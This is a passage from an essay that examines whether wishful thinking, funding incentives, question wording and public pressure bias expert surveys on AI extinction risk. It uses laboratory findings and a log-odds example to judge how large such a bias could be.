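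Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied to such criticisms in *FAQ*. She says funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please funders. Much of the survey's money went to paying participants $50 each, to persuade a wider range of researchers to answer. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. About 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit in protest at the questions about extinction.

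Her best evidence is that people who had given little or no thought to the social effects of machines smarter than humans also gave a median of 5 percent. They are unlikely to have answered out of worry about extinction, so an excess of worried participants probably did not produce the headline figure.

Her argument about funding is less convincing, because a surveyor could be biased without trying to please anyone, as agents paid a fixed fee were in the auditing experiments.

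Dietterich objects that asking about extinction may lead people to imagine how it could happen and so raise their estimates. The answers of less interested researchers don't meet this objection either, because everyone read the same questions. In an earlier study, people gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower when they were asked for odds in the form "1 in X" and given examples of rare events, such as being killed by lightning. Grace replies that someone who thinks the risk is tiny would write 0 or 1 percent, not 5, and that only one study has found such a large effect. This is a reasonable defense of the AI researchers' answers, but she also accepts that their forecasts are unreliable and vary with the wording of the question.

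### How the experiments compare

Wishes probably influence AI forecasts more than they influenced card players, partly because the forecasts are hard to check. Nobody will be left to check them if AI kills everyone, and survival wouldn't prove an estimate of 10 percent wrong. The evidence is also open to interpretation, since experts disagree about whether the behavior of today's systems reveals much about future ones. Catastrophe is also frightening, and in the experiments with electric shocks and financial losses, people leaned most toward the comforting answer when the evidence was least clear.

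Experts have also held their views for much longer than participants in an experiment, and those views may influence where they work, whom they talk to and which papers they read.

On the other hand, surveys usually ask experts for probabilities, and in most of the experiments wishes influenced probabilities less than predictions. This is only partly reassuring, because experts have no known proportion to repeat, as participants in the card experiments did. Being asked for a probability may make experts think more carefully about the evidence, but the evidence would still be incomplete.

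The severity effect could instead raise estimates, especially because governments and companies can still act on them. These conditions make some bias plausible, but they do not show whether the typical estimate is too high or too low.

### An example with log-odds

Converting probabilities to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, helps show how much a bias of the size found in the laboratory might matter. A probability of 10 percent means odds of 1 to 9, or about −2.2 log-odds units. Adding a fixed number of units multiplies the odds by the same factor, whatever the starting probability.

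Assume that experts' estimates have a standard deviation of 2 log-odds units. If the typical estimate is 10 percent, about two thirds of experts would then answer between 1.5 and 45 percent. The average effect of desire on judgments of realistic events in the 2007 meta-analysis was a g of 0.20, or a fifth of a standard deviation. Here that is 0.4 units, which multiplies or divides the odds by about 1.5:

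| Unbiased estimate | Biased upward | Biased downward |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 14% | 7% |
| 50% | 60% | 40% |

The table only illustrates the scale of such a bias and is not suitable for correcting an expert's estimate. It assumes a spread of 2 units. Half of the safety leaders gave answers between 14 and 50 percent, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.3 units if their answers follow a bell curve. With that spread, the same g would move an estimate of 10 percent only to about 13 or 8 percent.

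The g of 0.20 is also uncertain, and it comes mostly from comparing people with opposite wishes. Someone with a wish might differ from a neutral person by only half as much. There is also no reason to think that a wish shifts experts' estimates by a fixed fraction of the standard deviation. If a few people with extreme views joined a survey, the standard deviation would rise, and so would the correction, even though nobody else's wishes had changed.

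The example suggests that a bias this small could not explain the public disagreement. The distance between 1 percent and 95 percent is about 7.5 log-odds units, which is nearly nineteen times the shift in the table. People who give those two answers must disagree about much more, such as how soon AI will surpass humans and how hard it will be to control.

### What experts believe and what they report

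An expert can also misreport an unbiased belief. Someone who thinks the risk is 60 percent may say 20 to avoid sounding like a crank or starting a panic, while someone who thinks it is 5 percent may say 10 because she wants governments to take precautions. Which estimates are embarrassing also depends on the audience. An estimate of 50 percent might seem too high at a bank, and 1 percent might seem too low at an organization that exists to prevent AI catastrophe.

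*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* says that Hinton resigned from Google to speak freely about the risks of AI. If so, his job had limited what he felt able to say, but it had not necessarily changed what he believed.

Saeri and colleagues say that some of their experts may work for organizations with commercial or policy interests in AI. They argue that collecting answers anonymously and reporting only combined results limits the influence of those interests. Anonymity protects experts from embarrassment and so gives them less reason to adjust their answers, but it cannot correct a sincere bias. Averaging does not help either if most experts lean the same way.

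People can also influence a survey by refusing to answer. In the 2024 version of the AI Impacts survey, Grace invited people who did not take part to explain why. Only twelve did, but two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research, such as more attention to long-term risks at the expense of current problems.

Proper scoring rules, the usual way to encourage honest probabilities, fail when the event is human extinction. A forecaster cannot spend her payment if it happens, so she maximizes the money she can spend by reporting a probability of zero, whatever she believes.

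Researchers can still score forecasts of smaller events whose outcomes will be known sooner. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 50 percent chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. If employees of AI companies repeatedly underestimated harms from AI over the next few years while safety researchers repeatedly overestimated them, that would be better evidence of bias than the gap between their estimates of extinction risk. It would not show whether the forecasters believed the numbers they gave.

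Researchers could also randomly assign some experts to answer by name and others anonymously, to measure how much publicity changes their answers. If the anonymous answers of company staff and safety researchers still differed, that gap could come from biased beliefs, selection or honest disagreement.

### The best cases for and against suspicion

The best reason to suspect bias in experts' estimates is that experts work under the conditions in which people seem least able to notice their own bias. They have to interpret ambiguous evidence, often after defending a position in public, and they get no feedback on the final outcome. In the auditing experiments, a few hours on one side of a sale produced a large gap between the two sides' private valuations, with a g of about 1.2. If opposing roles had the same effect on AI experts, and the spread were again 2 log-odds units, two people who would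 both have said 10 percent could end up at 3 and 27 percent without either being dishonest.

The best argument against a large desirability bias in expert estimates is that the available data show little sign of one in the field as a whole. Researchers in universities and industry gave the same median estimate in 2023, and so did people who had hardly thought about the subject. Forecasters did not tend to predict that AI would arrive conveniently within their own lifetimes. Experts expect both more benefit and more harm from AI than the public does. Some experts have an interest in high estimates and others in low ones, so a critic who discounts high estimates because safety researchers need funding should also discount low ones because companies want to avoid regulation.

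The evidence against a large bias applies mainly to broad samples of researchers, and much less to the people with the most at stake, such as the founders of AI companies and the leaders of safety organizations. There are few of them, they chose their roles partly because of what they already believed, and no one has randomly assigned them to a side.
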